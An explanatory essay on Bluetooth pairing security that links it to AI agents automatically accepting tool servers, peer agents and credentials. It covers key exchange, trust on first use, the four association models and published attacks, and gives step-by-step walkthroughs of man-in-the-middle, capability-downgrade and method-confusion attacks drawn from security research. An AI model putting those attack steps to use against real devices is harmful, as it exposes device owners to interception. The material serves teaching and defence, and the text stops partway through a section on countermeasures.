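# Silent pairing in Bluetooth and out-of-band verification for AI agents that accept peers and tools automatically

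## The problem of first contact

Pairing is the procedure by which two Bluetooth devices that have not connected before agree on a shared secret and store it. They use this secret, called a link key, to recognise each other and encrypt their traffic on every later connection, so a mistake during pairing affects those connections too. Some products pair silently, with no prompt or notice to the owner. AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, are now in a similar position. They come across new devices, services, other agents and access keys, and some agents accept these without asking anyone. The standard remedy in cryptography is out-of-band verification, which means checking a key or an identity over a second channel. It works well against one particular attack but does little about several other problems.

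A phone sends a pairing request to wireless earbuds it has never connected to. Each device reports what screen and buttons it has, and the earbuds report none. The two then exchange keys and store the link key. Tarlogic's *Pairing without user interaction*, a test procedure from a Spanish security company, documents such a pairing with Galaxy Buds. It completed without confirmation or notification, which counts as a failed test. The testers pointed out that both earbuds had buttons that could have been used for "yes" and "no".

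Suppose an agent has to arrange a meeting and has the address of a booking service that its owner has never used. The service runs a tool server, a program that offers functions for agents to call. The agent's software requests the list of tools and gets back names, descriptions and input formats. The model reads that text and picks a function, and the software sends the call. The usual protocol for this is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The July 2026 revision removed MCP's opening handshake, and every request now carries its own protocol version and client capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026, change list). First contact is therefore the first request, and any decision about trust has to happen in the agent's own software or in a separate login step.

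### What a key exchange achieves

Two parties who wanted to encrypt their messages once had to share a key beforehand, by courier or registered mail. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) showed how two strangers can agree on a shared secret even if others read the whole exchange.

The method uses arithmetic that is easy in one direction and very hard in the other. Everyone knows a large prime number $p$ and a base $g$. Alice picks a random private number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder when $p$ divides $g^a$. Bob picks $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Alice raises the number she received to the power $a$, Bob raises his to the power $b$, and both get $g^{ab} \bmod p$.

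van Oorschot (2021), in *Computer Security and the Internet*, suggests $p = 11$ and $g = 2$ for trying this with pencil and paper. Say Alice picks 3 and Bob picks 4. Alice sends 8, because $2^3 = 8$. Bob sends 5, because $2^4 = 16$, which leaves 5. Alice computes $5^3 = 125$, which leaves 4, and Bob computes $8^4 = 4096$, which also leaves 4. That is their key. An eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5, and needs one of the private exponents to go further. With a prime this small she can try them all. For a 200-bit prime, Diffie and Hellman put the honest parties' work at no more than 400 multiplications and the eavesdropper's at about $10^{30}$ operations, using the best method they knew. Bluetooth now runs the same kind of exchange on elliptic curves, where the arithmetic differs but the logic is the same.

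### An attacker with two keys

Bob can't tell from this arithmetic whether the 8 came from Alice. Suppose Charlie can intercept messages as well as read them. He picks his own private number, 9, and computes $2^9 = 512$, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. When Alice sends her 8, he holds it back and sends Bob the 6. When Bob replies with 5, Charlie holds that back too and sends Alice the 6. Alice now computes $6^3$, which leaves 7, and Bob computes $6^4$, which leaves 9. Charlie can work out both results, since he has their public numbers and his own private one.

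| | Alice's key | Bob's key | Charlie's keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 4 | 4 | none |
| Charlie in the middle | 7 | 9 | 7 and 9 |

This is a man-in-the-middle attack. Charlie decrypts each of Alice's messages with one key, reads or changes it, re-encrypts it with the other key and passes it on. Everything looks normal from either end because the encryption works against everyone except Charlie.

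Alice also can't expose Charlie by quizzing Bob over the same connection. Van Oorschot points out that if she asks for a password that only Bob should know, Charlie can ask Bob for it and relay the answer. He compares this to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters by correspondence and seems strong to both because he copies each one's moves to the other.

Diffie and Hellman treated privacy and authentication as separate problems from the beginning. In their scheme, users don't send their public numbers to each other but place them in a public file, next to their names and addresses. If nobody can tamper with the file, a user who appears in person once can prove who they are many times over. The scheme therefore removed the need for a secret channel but still relied on a trustworthy one. Two Bluetooth devices have no such file. Sethi, Peltonen and Aura (2019) explain in *Misbinding Attacks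 on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* that the devices typically start without any knowledge of each other's keys or identifiers, and may not even have identifiers yet.

### Four questions inside "trust"

When people say that one device trusts another, they may mean any of four things:

1. Privacy: can an outsider read the traffic?
2. Identity: who holds the key at the other end?
3. Intention: did the owner want this connection?
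4. Permission: what may the other side do once it has connected?

A plain Diffie–Hellman exchange protects privacy against someone who only listens. It doesn't verify identity, so an active attacker, Charlie, can set up the encrypted channel with Alice himself and read what she sends. The *Simple Pairing Whitepaper* (2006), which describes modern Bluetooth pairing, lists protection against passive eavesdropping and man-in-the-middle attacks as its security goals, but neither goal covers intention or permission.

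Pairing can connect devices the user did not intend to connect, even when the cryptography works correctly. If a neighbour's phone pairs with someone's headphones, the channel may be private and the key may really belong to the neighbour's phone, but the headphones are still paired with the wrong phone. Sethi and colleagues argue that in device pairing the user's physical access to the devices determines which two belong together. A key alone does not show which devices those are. They also note that Just Works, the one of Bluetooth's four association models in which nobody compares anything, can connect a device to the wrong partner by accident as well as by attack.

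Permission is a separate problem, and keys tend to outlive the reasons for issuing them. This has happened with SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to remote servers. In *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements*, Ylonen (2019) reports that about 90% of the keys with login rights at several large financial institutions were unused, and that about 10% of keys across the organisations he had worked with granted full administrator access. Those keys could all be genuine, but nobody withdrew the access when the need for it ended, and SSH keys don't expire.

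### Trust on first use

SSH is also the familiar example of a compromise on identity. Each server has a host key, and a client program should have a copy of it before connecting, but usually doesn't. Bortzmeyer (2008) reproduces the message the user then sees, which contains a warning that the program can't establish the server's authenticity, a fingerprint of the key (a short digest, here sixteen pairs of hexadecimal digits) and a yes-or-no question. If the user types "yes", the program stores the key and compares it with the one the server presents on later visits.

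This is trust on first use, which *Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) defines as accepting and storing a key for a claimed identity without authenticating the claim. Later connections are safe from a man-in-the-middle if no such attack succeeded during the first one, so the period of danger shrinks to a single contact. An attacker who did succeed during that contact has to stay in the path to avoid detection, because the first time the client reaches the real server directly, the keys won't match and a warning will appear.

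The same warning also appears when an administrator has merely reinstalled the server. Dukhovni notes that users may find it difficult to tell routine key changes from an attack. Ylonen estimates that in an environment of 100,000 servers, some 2,000 may be reinstalled on any given day, typically with new host keys. He also reports, from his own experience and earlier research, that users generally accept unknown host keys without checking them.

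*The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) concedes that an unchecked first connection protects against passive listening but is open to a man-in-the-middle attack. It advises against allowing such connections by default but still permits them, arguing that security people find too awkward to use protects nobody, and that older alternatives such as telnet were much worse. Thirteen years later, Ylonen judged that this approach, known as trust on first use, had been great for grass-roots adoption and works in small, stable settings with knowledgeable users, but offers little security in large, changing ones. Trust on first use is clearly better than no encryption, but it protects against an active attacker only if users check the host key, which hardly anyone does.

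Silent pairing is even weaker. The earbuds in Tarlogic's test stored a key on first contact, much as an SSH client does, but the owner saw no fingerprint and had no chance to refuse.

### What makes a second channel count

Ylonen and Lonvick's own suggestion for closing the gap is to check the fingerprint some other way, for instance by telephone, on a secured web page or on a piece of paper. In the toy example Alice could ring Bob, whose voice she knows, and they would find that she has 7 and he has 9. (Real systems compare a digest or a short code, because reading out the key itself would give it away.)

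Out-of-band verification requires only that an attacker on the first channel not also control the second. Dukhovni likewise says that any channel meant to support authentication must itself resist man-in-the-middle attacks. Using a different app or wire is therefore not enough by itself. If malware on a laptop can alter both the SSH session and the web page showing the fingerprint, the page can't verify the session. The second channel often needn't be secret. If Alice reads a full-length fingerprint aloud to Bob, Charlie gains nothing by listening unless he can change what Bob hears or make a key with the same fingerprint.

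Nobody has to repeat the out-of-band check for each connection. Van Oorschot counts the ordinary web as a case of out-of-band setup, because browser makers ship the public keys of certification authorities inside the browser, which uses them to check the certificates of sites it has never visited. An agent that reaches a tool server over an encrypted web connection can use the same arrangement to get decent evidence that the server's key belongs to a particular domain name. The certificate doesn't show whether the agent's owner wants anything to do with that domain.

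A second channel can confirm identity, and so protect privacy against a man-in-the-middle, but it does not set permissions. It can also help show that the pairing is intended if a person carries out the check while looking at the right two devices.

### What agents accept

For agents, much of the difficulty lies in intention and permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity-standards body, describes agents as software that uses language models to interact with outside resources. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent has a model making decisions while it runs, so the owner can't list in advance everything the agent will do. South treats identity as preparation for the main question of whether this agent may perform this action, for this person, at this time.

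In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that contains the model is the host, and a connector inside it, the client, communicates with the server. The MCP specification describes tools as functions for the AI model to execute. Typical tools send an email or query a database. A peer agent is another agent, often under someone else's control, that exchanges tasks or data with the first. Agents commonly do this through the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, treats the other side as opaque. The caller receives a task number, the states that the task passes through and a card describing the other agent, but it can't see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Even a perfect identity check on a peer agent therefore doesn't tell the calling agent's owner how the peer will do the work.

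An agent system auto-accepts when it takes in a new device, tool, peer agent or credential without a person deciding at that moment. The device might be a second laptop requesting to join the system, and the peer might be an agent found in a public registry. When the system accepts a tool, the server's description of that tool becomes part of what the model reads. A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets its holder prove an identity or use a permission. Services can also accept strangers automatically. MCP's early approach let any client register with a server and obtain credentials, which South calls a critical security flaw because it produces large numbers of anonymous clients.

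South expects the obvious fix, asking the owner every time, to fail as agents multiply, because users would face thousands of authorisation requests and begin to approve them by reflex. The SSH evidence supports this. SSH users already get a prompt showing the fingerprint, and most type "yes" without checking it.

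## Secure Simple Pairing and its four ways of checking a key

Before version 2.1 of the standard, two Bluetooth devices paired with a PIN. The user typed the same digits into both or, if one was a headset with no keys, typed its fixed code into the other. The PIN was the only secret that went into the link key, so an eavesdropper who recorded the pairing and one authentication exchange could try PINs until one matched the recording. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities. Chang and Shmatikov (2007), in *Formal Analysis of Authentication in Bluetooth Device Pairing*, confirmed this attack with ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker. A longer PIN would have helped, since sixteen random digits give about 53 bits of uncertainty and sixteen random letters and digits about 95, according to the *Simple Pairing Whitepaper*. But many devices used four digits or a well-known fixed code.

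Secure Simple Pairing replaced PINs in Bluetooth version 2.1. It starts with an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange, so an eavesdropper faces the same hard problem whether the user types six digits or nothing. The whitepaper put the strength of the original curve at about 95 bits, about the same as a sixteen-character PIN. The old PIN was used to compute the key, but any digits the user still handles only check a key exchange that has already taken place. A stranger who reads them off the screen still can't decrypt a recording of the traffic.

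The standard offers four ways of handling this check, called association models. In Numeric Comparison, the user compares numbers on two screens. In Passkey Entry, the user copies a number from one device to the other or types the same number into both. Out of Band moves the check to another channel, such as near-field communication (NFC), the very short-range radio used for contactless payment. Just Works omits the check.

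Bluetooth Low Energy (LE), the low-power variant found in watches and sensors, arrived in version 4.0 with a weaker pairing procedure. Phan and Mingard, in *Analyzing the Secure Simple Pairing in Bluetooth v4.0*, note that it had no Numeric Comparison and that its Just Works and Passkey Entry did not use Diffie–Hellman, which made secrets guessable again. According to the *Bluetooth Security and Privacy Best Practices Guide* (2023) from Bluetooth SIG, the industry group that publishes the standard, the temporary key in this older LE procedure is zero for Just Works and a six-digit number for Passkey Entry. Someone who has recorded the pairing therefore needs one guess in the first case and at most a million in the second. Version 4.2 added LE Secure Connections, which, as Bluetooth SIG describes it, uses elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman and has all four models. It works so much like Secure Simple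 Pairing that one description covers both.

### The five phases

The two devices first exchange information about their screens and input keys, which determines the association model. They then go through five phases. In this description, A is the device that starts the pairing and B is the other.

1. **Public key exchange.** A sends its public key $PK_a$, B replies with $PK_b$, and both compute the shared Diffie–Hellman secret, $DHKey$. A device may keep one key pair for its whole life.
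2. **Authentication stage 1.** The devices, usually with the user's help, check that nobody swapped the public keys. Only this phase differs between the models.
3. **Authentication stage 2.** Each device proves that it finished the same exchange with the same inputs.
4. **Link key calculation.** Both compute the link key from $DHKey$ and the random numbers they exchanged in stage 1.
5. **Encryption.** They derive an encryption key from the link key and switch encryption on.

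Stage 2 consists of two check values. Madugula and Wei (2021), in *An Enhanced Passkey Entry Protocol for Secure Simple Pairing in Bluetooth*, working from version 5.2 of the standard, give them as

$$E_a = f3(DHKey, N_a, N_b, r_b, IOcap_A, A, B)$$

$$E_b = f3(DHKey, N_b, N_a, r_a, IOcap_B, B, A)$$

$N_a$ and $N_b$ are the random numbers from stage 1. The values $r_a$ and $r_b$ hold the passkey or the out-of-band random values, and they are zero in the other two models. $IOcap$ stands for the capabilities each device declared, and the final $A$ and $B$ are the devices' Bluetooth addresses. A sends $E_a$, B computes the same value and aborts if the two differ, and then B sends $E_b$ for A to check. (The 2006 draft in the whitepaper has $r_a$ and $r_b$ the other way round.)

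The link key is then

$$LK = f2(DHKey, N_a, N_b, \text{"btlk"}, A, B)$$

where "btlk" is a fixed label. Because $N_a$ and $N_b$ are new each time, two devices that pair again get a new link key even if they reuse their old key pairs.

The functions are keyed hashes, which scramble their inputs irreversibly. For instance, $f1(U,V,X,Z)$ is the first 128 bits of HMAC-SHA-256 applied to $U$, $V$ and $Z$ with $X$ as the key. LE Secure Connections has its own set, which Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of BLE Secure Connection Pairing*, set out in full:

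| Job | Secure Simple Pairing | LE Secure Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in stage 1 | f1 | f4 |
| Six-digit number | g | g2 |
| Check values in stage 2 | f3 | f6 |
| Long-term key | f2 | f5 |

Stage 1 has to catch a man-in-the-middle, because stage 2 can't do so by itself. Charlie, the attacker from the toy example, shares one $DHKey$ with A and a different one with B. If he also knows $r_a$ and $r_b$, he can compute every check value that either side expects.

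### Numeric Comparison

This model suits two devices that can each show six digits and take a yes or no, such as a phone and a laptop. Stage 1 runs as follows:

1. A and B each pick a random 128-bit number, $N_a$ and $N_b$. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce because it serves only once.
2. B sends $C_b = f1(PK_b, PK_a, N_b, 0)$.
3. A sends $N_a$.
4. B sends $N_b$. A recomputes $C_b$ from it and aborts if the result differs.
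5. Both devices compute $V = g(PK_a, PK_b, N_a, N_b) \bmod 10^6$ and show it.

The function $g$ returns the last 32 bits of a SHA-256 hash. In the whitepaper's example, those bits are 19,838,762 in decimal, and the screens show the last six digits, 838762. The user presses "yes" on both devices if the numbers match.

The value $C_b$ is a commitment, which binds B to $N_b$ without revealing it. Without this commitment, Charlie could make both screens show the same number. He first completes the exchange with B, whose screen will show 838762. After receiving A's nonce, but before answering, he tries replies on his own computer until he finds one that makes A's formula also give 838762. Each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so he needs about a million hashes on average, which takes an ordinary laptop about a second. The user then sees 838762 on both screens and approves the pairing,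 unaware that Charlie is between the two devices.

The commitment forces Charlie to choose the nonce he sends A before A reveals $N_a$. He can't compute A's number without $N_a$, and once it arrives he can't change his nonce. If he completes the exchange with A first, he knows A's number, but he still has to send B a nonce before B reveals its own, and he can't guess 128 random bits. Whichever device he leaves until last shows a number he couldn't choose, and it matches the other device's number with probability 0.000001. This is why, in Bluetooth SIG's walk-through, B must send $C_b$ before it receives $N_a$, and A must send $N_a$ before it receives $N_b$.

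The one-in-a-million figure was a design choice. The *Simple Pairing Whitepaper* found no accepted figure for consumer devices. It settled on six digits because they met a US government standard for authentication and seemed hardly more trouble for users than a four-digit bank card PIN. It also relied on failed attacks being visible. Charlie would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of success, and nearly every failure would show a person two different numbers.

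The comparison also helps the user see whether the right two devices are connecting. Many Bluetooth devices don't have unique names, so the user may not be able to tell from a list of nearby devices.

Lindell, in *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode*, proved the version 2.1 protocol secure under stated assumptions about its hash functions. The proof covers only one model and does not account for people who press "yes" without looking. Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, observe that earlier analyses often confirmed the security of single models, while practical attacks exploited a device's support for several. According to Phan and Mingard, Chang and Shmatikov showed a further gap when one device runs several pairings at once, because two equal numbers may then belong to different sessions.

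### Passkey Entry

To pair a keyboard that has no screen, the computer shows six random digits and the user types them on the keyboard. If neither device has a screen, the user makes up a number and types it into both.

Six decimal digits fit into 20 bits, and the devices check them one bit at a time. Write $r_{ai}$ and $r_{bi}$ for bit $i$ of the passkey as A and B know it. In each of twenty rounds:

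1. Both devices pick fresh 128-bit nonces, $N_{ai}$ and $N_{bi}$.
2. A sends $C_{ai} = f1(PK_a, PK_b, N_{ai}, r_{ai})$ and B sends $C_{bi} = f1(PK_b, PK_a, N_{bi}, r_{bi})$.
3. A reveals $N_{ai}$. B puts its own copy of the bit into the formula and aborts if the result isn't $C_{ai}$.
4. B reveals $N_{bi}$, and A does the same check.

The nonces from the last round become $N_a$ and $N_b$ in stage 2.

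Committing to the whole passkey at once would be quicker, but Charlie could then pose as the keyboard, send the computer a fake commitment and wait for it to reveal its nonce. Using the nonce, he could test all million passkeys against the computer's commitment within about a second. The computer would abort because his commitment was wrong, but the keyboard would still be waiting, and he could pair with it using the correct passkey.

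Charlie learns much less when the passkey is checked one bit at a time. Suppose the computer starts the pairing. Charlie has to commit to each bit before the computer reveals its nonce, so he is right half the time. When he is wrong, the computer stops, and he has learned only the bits up to that point, two on average. The whitepaper says that attacking first one side and then the other gains him at most two bits over a plain one-in-a-million guess. This fits the average run, but lucky runs raise the odds. Summed over every point at which the computer might stop him, his chance of pairing with the keyboard alone is about 20 in a million. To get past both devices he has to guess all twenty bits, and his chance is again about one in a million.

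Charlie also can't relay the two devices' messages unchanged, because each commitment includes both public keys, and the computer's commitment contains his key where the keyboard's should be.

Charlie can get around this if the computer accepts its own public key from him. He sends the computer's key back to it, followed by each of its commitments and nonces. Every check succeeds because the computer generated the values it is checking. Charlie can't finish that pairing without the computer's private key, but after twenty rounds he has learned the whole passkey and can use it to pair with the keyboard. Version 5.4 of the standard recommends that devices reject a key whose x-coordinate matches their own, and version 6.0 requires it, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Bluetooth Security*.

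A passkey is also safe for only one pairing. Anyone who recorded a complete run has both public keys, all the nonces and all the commitments. For each round, the eavesdropper computes $f1$ with the bit set to 0. If the result doesn't match the recorded commitment, the bit was 1, so twenty hashes reveal the passkey. This does no harm if the passkey is never used again, because the link key also depends on $DHKey$. But Madugula and Wei expect users to reuse passkeys as they reuse passwords, and they note that a device might too, since the standard doesn't cover the program that generates them. They cite an earlier attack on reused passkeys that used software-controlled radios and succeeded 90% of the time.

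### Out of Band

Here the devices exchange a message over another channel before the pairing begins, for instance when the user holds them together so that their NFC chips can communicate. A's message contains its Bluetooth address, a random number $r_a$ and the commitment

$$C_a = f1(PK_a, PK_a, r_a, 0)$$

B's message contains its address, $r_b$ and $C_b = f1(PK_b, PK_b, r_b, 0)$. Each device puts its own public key in both key inputs of $f1$ because it may not have the other's yet. The devices then exchange public keys over Bluetooth, and each recomputes the other's commitment from the key it received. If Charlie has substituted his own key, the result won't match the commitment sent over NFC.

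When NFC messages go both ways, each side can check the other's key this way, and the exchange needn't be secret, for the same reason that Alice could read her fingerprint aloud.

Often only one device can send data out of band. For example, a loudspeaker may have a passive NFC tag, which a phone can read but which can't read anything from the phone. The phone gets $r_b$ and $C_b$ from the tag and can verify the loudspeaker's key. The loudspeaker receives nothing out of band, so $r_a$ is zero. Its only evidence about the phone is that $E_a$ contains $r_b$, which shows that the sender has read the tag. If Charlie has also read the tag, he can provide the same evidence and pose as the phone, though he still can't pose as the loudspeaker.

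The random number must therefore be secret in one-way transfer. The whitepaper proposes generating a new one each time or restricting access to the device that sends it. A printed tag with a fixed value on the outside of a product in a shop does neither. Shi and colleagues found the same distinction using Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof that a protocol is secure or an attack on it. They modelled 84 combinations of devices and looked for the weakest assumptions under which each was safe. One-way transfer needed a channel that was both secret and tamper-proof, while two-way transfer stayed secure even when the attacker could read the channel.

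Out of Band can be the strongest of the four models because a person doesn't have to read or type anything, so the values can be 128 bits long instead of six digits. But both devices need matching hardware, and the user has to start with the second channel. The whitepaper's design doesn't provide for starting to pair over Bluetooth and then using NFC for the check.

Touching two devices together also doesn't guarantee that any check takes place. In a negotiated NFC handover both devices send data, while in a static handover one device reads a tag. The NFC Forum's *Bluetooth Secure Simple Pairing* gives developers examples of both. In *Bluetooth Simple Pairing*, a set of compatibility tests for NFC products, a negotiated handover has to include the commitment and the random number. For a static tag on a classic Bluetooth device, the tests look for the address, the type of device, its name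 and its services. A tag with only that information saves the user from searching through a list but gives the phone nothing to check a key against, even though the touch feels the same to the user as a negotiated handover.

### Just Works

Just Works uses the same protocol as Numeric Comparison. B commits to its nonce, the devices exchange nonces, and A checks the commitment. But the devices don't show anyone the six-digit number, and they continue as if the user had confirmed it.

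If Charlie is in the middle, the two numbers differ 999,999 times out of a million, as in Numeric Comparison, but each device has only its own. Comparing the numbers over Bluetooth wouldn't help, since Charlie controls that connection.

According to the Bluetooth SIG's guide, some versions of Just Works still protect against eavesdroppers. In Secure Simple Pairing and LE Secure Connections, someone who records the pairing can't decrypt that connection or any later one, but in the older LE procedure the recording is enough to decrypt them all. In every version, a man-in-the-middle who is present during pairing can read and alter traffic on that connection and later ones.

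For a headphone maker this can be a sensible trade-off. A screen adds expense and takes up space, a keypad would be impractical on an earbud, and NFC works only with phones that have it. When the designers were writing, the realistic alternative was a fixed four-digit PIN, which offered hardly any protection even from eavesdroppers. The whitepaper rightly rates Just Works as considerably more secure than that. Phan and Mingard thought that pairings between devices with neither screen nor keypad, such as a headset and a car, might be more common than those with a passkey.

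Charlie's task is also harder than an eavesdropper's. He has to be within range during the minute or so when the owner pairs the headphones, and intercept both sides. Afterwards, like the attacker on a first SSH connection, he has to stay in the path, or the phone and the headphones won't connect. The whitepaper expects users to notice the failure. They might, but it looks more like an ordinary fault than an attack. The guide advises pairing once, out of range of any attacker, and storing the key. It also asks makers who have to use Just Works to warn customers against pairing in public places.

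An unchecked key poses a greater risk if a device later treats it as a checked one. Suppose a watch pairs by Just Works to share step counts, which need no authentication, and the phone stores the key. Later the watch asks for messages, which do need authentication. If the phone accepts the stored key, a man-in-the-middle who intercepted the first pairing can get the messages too. The guide therefore tells developers to keep track of how they obtained each key and not to use an unauthenticated one for protected data. It says the specification does not address this case directly.

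Just Works also doesn't have to be silent. The whitepaper lets the manufacturer decide whether to ask the user to accept the connection. A "Pair with this device?" prompt can't detect Charlie, but it lets the owner refuse an unwanted pairing. A device that pairs silently skips both the comparison and the request for consent, though the lack of a screen justifies skipping only the comparison.

### How the devices choose a model

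In their opening messages the devices exchange three things that matter for the choice: whether either has received out-of-band data, whether it requires protection against a man-in-the-middle, and what input and output it has. Shi and colleagues set out the rules for LE Secure Connections. If either device has out-of-band data, they use Out of Band. Failing that, if neither requires man-in-the-middle protection, they use Just Works, even if both have excellent screens. In all other cases the declared capabilities decide:

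| | Display only | Display and yes/no | Keyboard only | Neither input nor output | Keyboard and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Display only** | Just Works | Just Works | Passkey | Just Works | Passkey |
| **Display and yes/no** | Just Works | Numeric | Passkey | Just Works | Numeric |
| **Keyboard only** | Passkey | Passkey | Passkey | Just Works | Passkey |
| **Neither input nor output** | Just Works | Just Works | Just Works | Just Works | Just Works |
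| **Keyboard and display** | Passkey | Numeric | Passkey | Just Works | Numeric |

Just Works fills 12 of the 25 cells, and nine of those involve a device with neither input nor output. One such device puts the pair in a Just Works cell, whatever the other device can do. A phone and an earbud can't use numeric comparison, for example, because the earbud has no screen to show the number.

Tarlogic's Galaxy Buds capture is an example of the rule. The testers recorded the messages between a laptop's Bluetooth chip and its operating system. The earbuds' capability response contained 0x03, the code for a device with neither input nor output, so Just Works was the only method available.

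That declaration was reasonable, because although the earbuds had buttons, none of the five classes describes a device with yes/no buttons and no display. Using the buttons for confirmation, as Tarlogic suggested, would have let the owner decide whether to pair, but it wouldn't have verified the key, since there was no number to compare. A maker could provide what amounts to a real Numeric Comparison by having the earbuds read out six digits through their speaker for the owner to compare with the phone's screen and confirm with a button.

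An attacker can weaken the check with a false declaration. They can program a laptop with a screen and keyboard to declare that it has neither input nor output, and any device that follows the table without further conditions will agree to Just Works. Tarlogic's testers use this method to look for the weakness. A product passes only if it requires man-in-the-middle protection and rejects any pairing that would end in Just Works.

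Charlie can do the same to two honest devices by changing their capability messages in transit, because the devices send these messages before they have authenticated anything. Phan and Mingard describe earlier work by Haataja and colleagues, who used this method to force devices that could have compared numbers into Just Works.

Stage 2 catches an attacker who changes the declared capabilities but leaves the public keys alone. The check values $E_a$ and $E_b$ include those capabilities, and the attacker can't correct them without knowing $DHKey$. Charlie has also replaced the public keys, so he shares a key with each device. He computes each device's check value from that key and the capabilities he reported to it, and both devices accept. Shi and colleagues found that he can also alter capabilities to put the two devices into mismatched models, though this attack depends on a mistake by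 the user.

A device can defend itself by setting a minimum security level for pairing and keeping to it. A phone pairing with a laptop should refuse Just Works, whatever capabilities the laptop appears to declare. Bluetooth SIG recommends that makers report capabilities accurately and advises against falling back to Just Works merely to get a connection when the data needs authentication. But a phone that always refused Just Works couldn't pair with ordinary headphones that offer nothing better. The phone therefore has to apply different minimums to different kinds of accessory, and at this stage it can identify the kind only from what the other device declares.

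### One attacker against all four

Suppose Charlie sits in a café next to someone pairing a phone with several devices. Each time, he intercepts the messages between the phone and the device and replaces both public keys with his own. He leaves the capability messages unchanged.

The phone and a laptop use Numeric Comparison. The phone shows 838762 and the laptop shows 204519. The numbers differ, so the owner presses "no" and the pairing ends. Charlie would have needed the laptop to show 838762 too, which happens once in a million attempts.

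When pairing with a keyboard, the phone uses Passkey Entry and shows 131313, which is 0010 0000 0000 1111 0001 in binary. Suppose the devices check the bits one at a time from the left. Charlie guesses 0 for each of the first three bits. The third bit is 1, so the phone aborts. He had a one-in-eight chance of getting through those three rounds, and would then have had to guess the other seventeen bits correctly.

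When the owner pairs the phone with a second phone, the two exchange commitments over NFC in both directions. Charlie can't alter that exchange, so he would need to find a public key that matches a 128-bit commitment. The owner then pairs the phone with earbuds that declare neither input nor output. This time Charlie completes one pairing with the phone and another with the earbuds, and the music still plays, so the owner doesn't notice the attack.

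| Model | What Charlie needs | His chance |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric Comparison | Two six-digit numbers that agree by luck | 1 in 1,000,000 per attempt |
| Passkey Entry | Twenty correct guesses in a row | About 1 in 1,000,000 per attempt |
| Out of Band, two-way | A key that fits a 128-bit commitment | About 1 in $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ per key tried |
| Just Works | Nothing further | Certain |

If Charlie did this to 10,000 pairings, he would succeed every time against Just Works, but would have about a 1% chance of succeeding even once against Numeric Comparison, provided the owners compared the numbers. He still needs an owner who is pairing a device, unless the accessory accepts new partners at any time, as some models with Google's quick-setup service Fast Pair did.

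## When the user's check fails: method confusion and misbinding

Numeric Comparison and Passkey Entry both rely on a six-digit number, which the user compares in the first and types in the second. Von Tschirschnitz, Peuckert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich showed in *Method Confusion Attack on Bluetooth Pairing* (2021) that an attacker can run a different pairing method with each device and rely on the user to type the number shown on one into the other. They call this method confusion.

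### How one number completes two pairings

Suppose the owner of a phone wants to pair it with a watch while Charlie is in range. He jams the watch's announcements and gives his own device the watch's name, so the phone lists only his. The owner taps it, and the attack continues:

1. Charlie tells the phone that he has a display and no keys. The phone selects Passkey Entry and waits for someone to type a number.
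2. Charlie contacts the watch and declares a display with yes/no buttons. The watch selects Numeric Comparison.
3. Charlie and the watch exchange keys and nonces, and both compute the same number, say 482913. The watch shows it and asks for confirmation.
4. Charlie adopts 482913 as his passkey for the pairing with the phone.
5. The owner sees a number on the watch and an empty box on the phone, types 482913 into the box and presses "yes" on the watch.

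Charlie passes all twenty rounds with the phone because he knows every bit of the passkey. The watch finishes pairing because someone pressed "yes". Each device now shares a valid key with Charlie, who relays the traffic between them.

Neither device made a cryptographic mistake. Numeric Comparison relies on the user comparing the numbers that the two devices computed, so the number needn't be secret. Here the phone computed no number, so the owner had nothing to compare. A passkey must be secret from the attacker, but the owner typed in one that Charlie already knew. Each protocol is sound if both devices run it, but nothing in the pairing verifies that they do.

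Refusing Just Works, the defence against a forced downgrade, doesn't stop the attack, because both devices end up with a key that counts as authenticated. The attack affects only products whose makers required a check. Von Tschirschnitz and colleagues found that these include watches from Samsung, Garmin and Fossil and the entertainment systems of the ten best-selling car models of 2019.

The researchers tried the attack on a Samsung watch and on a tanJack, a small device that generates codes for online banking, pairing each with an Android phone, an iPhone and a Windows laptop. The attack worked every time. With the tanJack, the roles were reversed, so the phone or laptop showed the comparison number and the banking device accepted it as a passkey.

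### Forty people and a banking device

The team ran a user study to find out whether owners would notice. They recruited 40 participants at a social event on a university campus, told them the study was about wireless connectivity and offered them a food voucher. The participants had to pair three devices with a Samsung phone: headphones that used NFC, earbuds that used Just Works, and the tanJack. They worked alone with the manufacturers' manuals and no time limit, and they knew they would get the voucher even if a pairing failed.

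The researchers attacked only the tanJack pairing. They simulated the jamming by pairing the tanJack with the phone beforehand and renaming it "Audi Q6", which kept the real device out of the list of available devices. The attacker's device appeared under the name printed on the tanJack.

Of the 40 participants, 37 typed the phone's comparison number into the tanJack and completed both pairings with the attacker. The other three gave up and blamed themselves or the connection, and none of the 40 suspected an attack.

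None of the 40 participants noticed, but as many as about 7% of similar people still might, and someone setting up their own bank account might be more careful than a volunteer with a borrowed device. But ordinary buyers would probably do no better, because the participants were young and technical (60% studied computer science) and 85% said they were used to wireless pairing. The study didn't test clearer instructions, so it can't show how much they would help.

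The participants had few clues. One was being asked for a "yes", which a device that displays a passkey doesn't need, but few people could know that. The researchers also looked at more than 35 popular devices, and none made its passkey display look significantly different from its comparison dialogue.

### Clearer wording or a new protocol

Von Tschirschnitz and colleagues proposed making every passkey odd and every comparison number even, so a phone would reject a comparison number such as 482912 if the user entered it as a passkey. This would raise an attacker's chance of guessing a number from one in a million to one in 500,000. It would also break some pairings with older devices, whose passkeys are even half the time.

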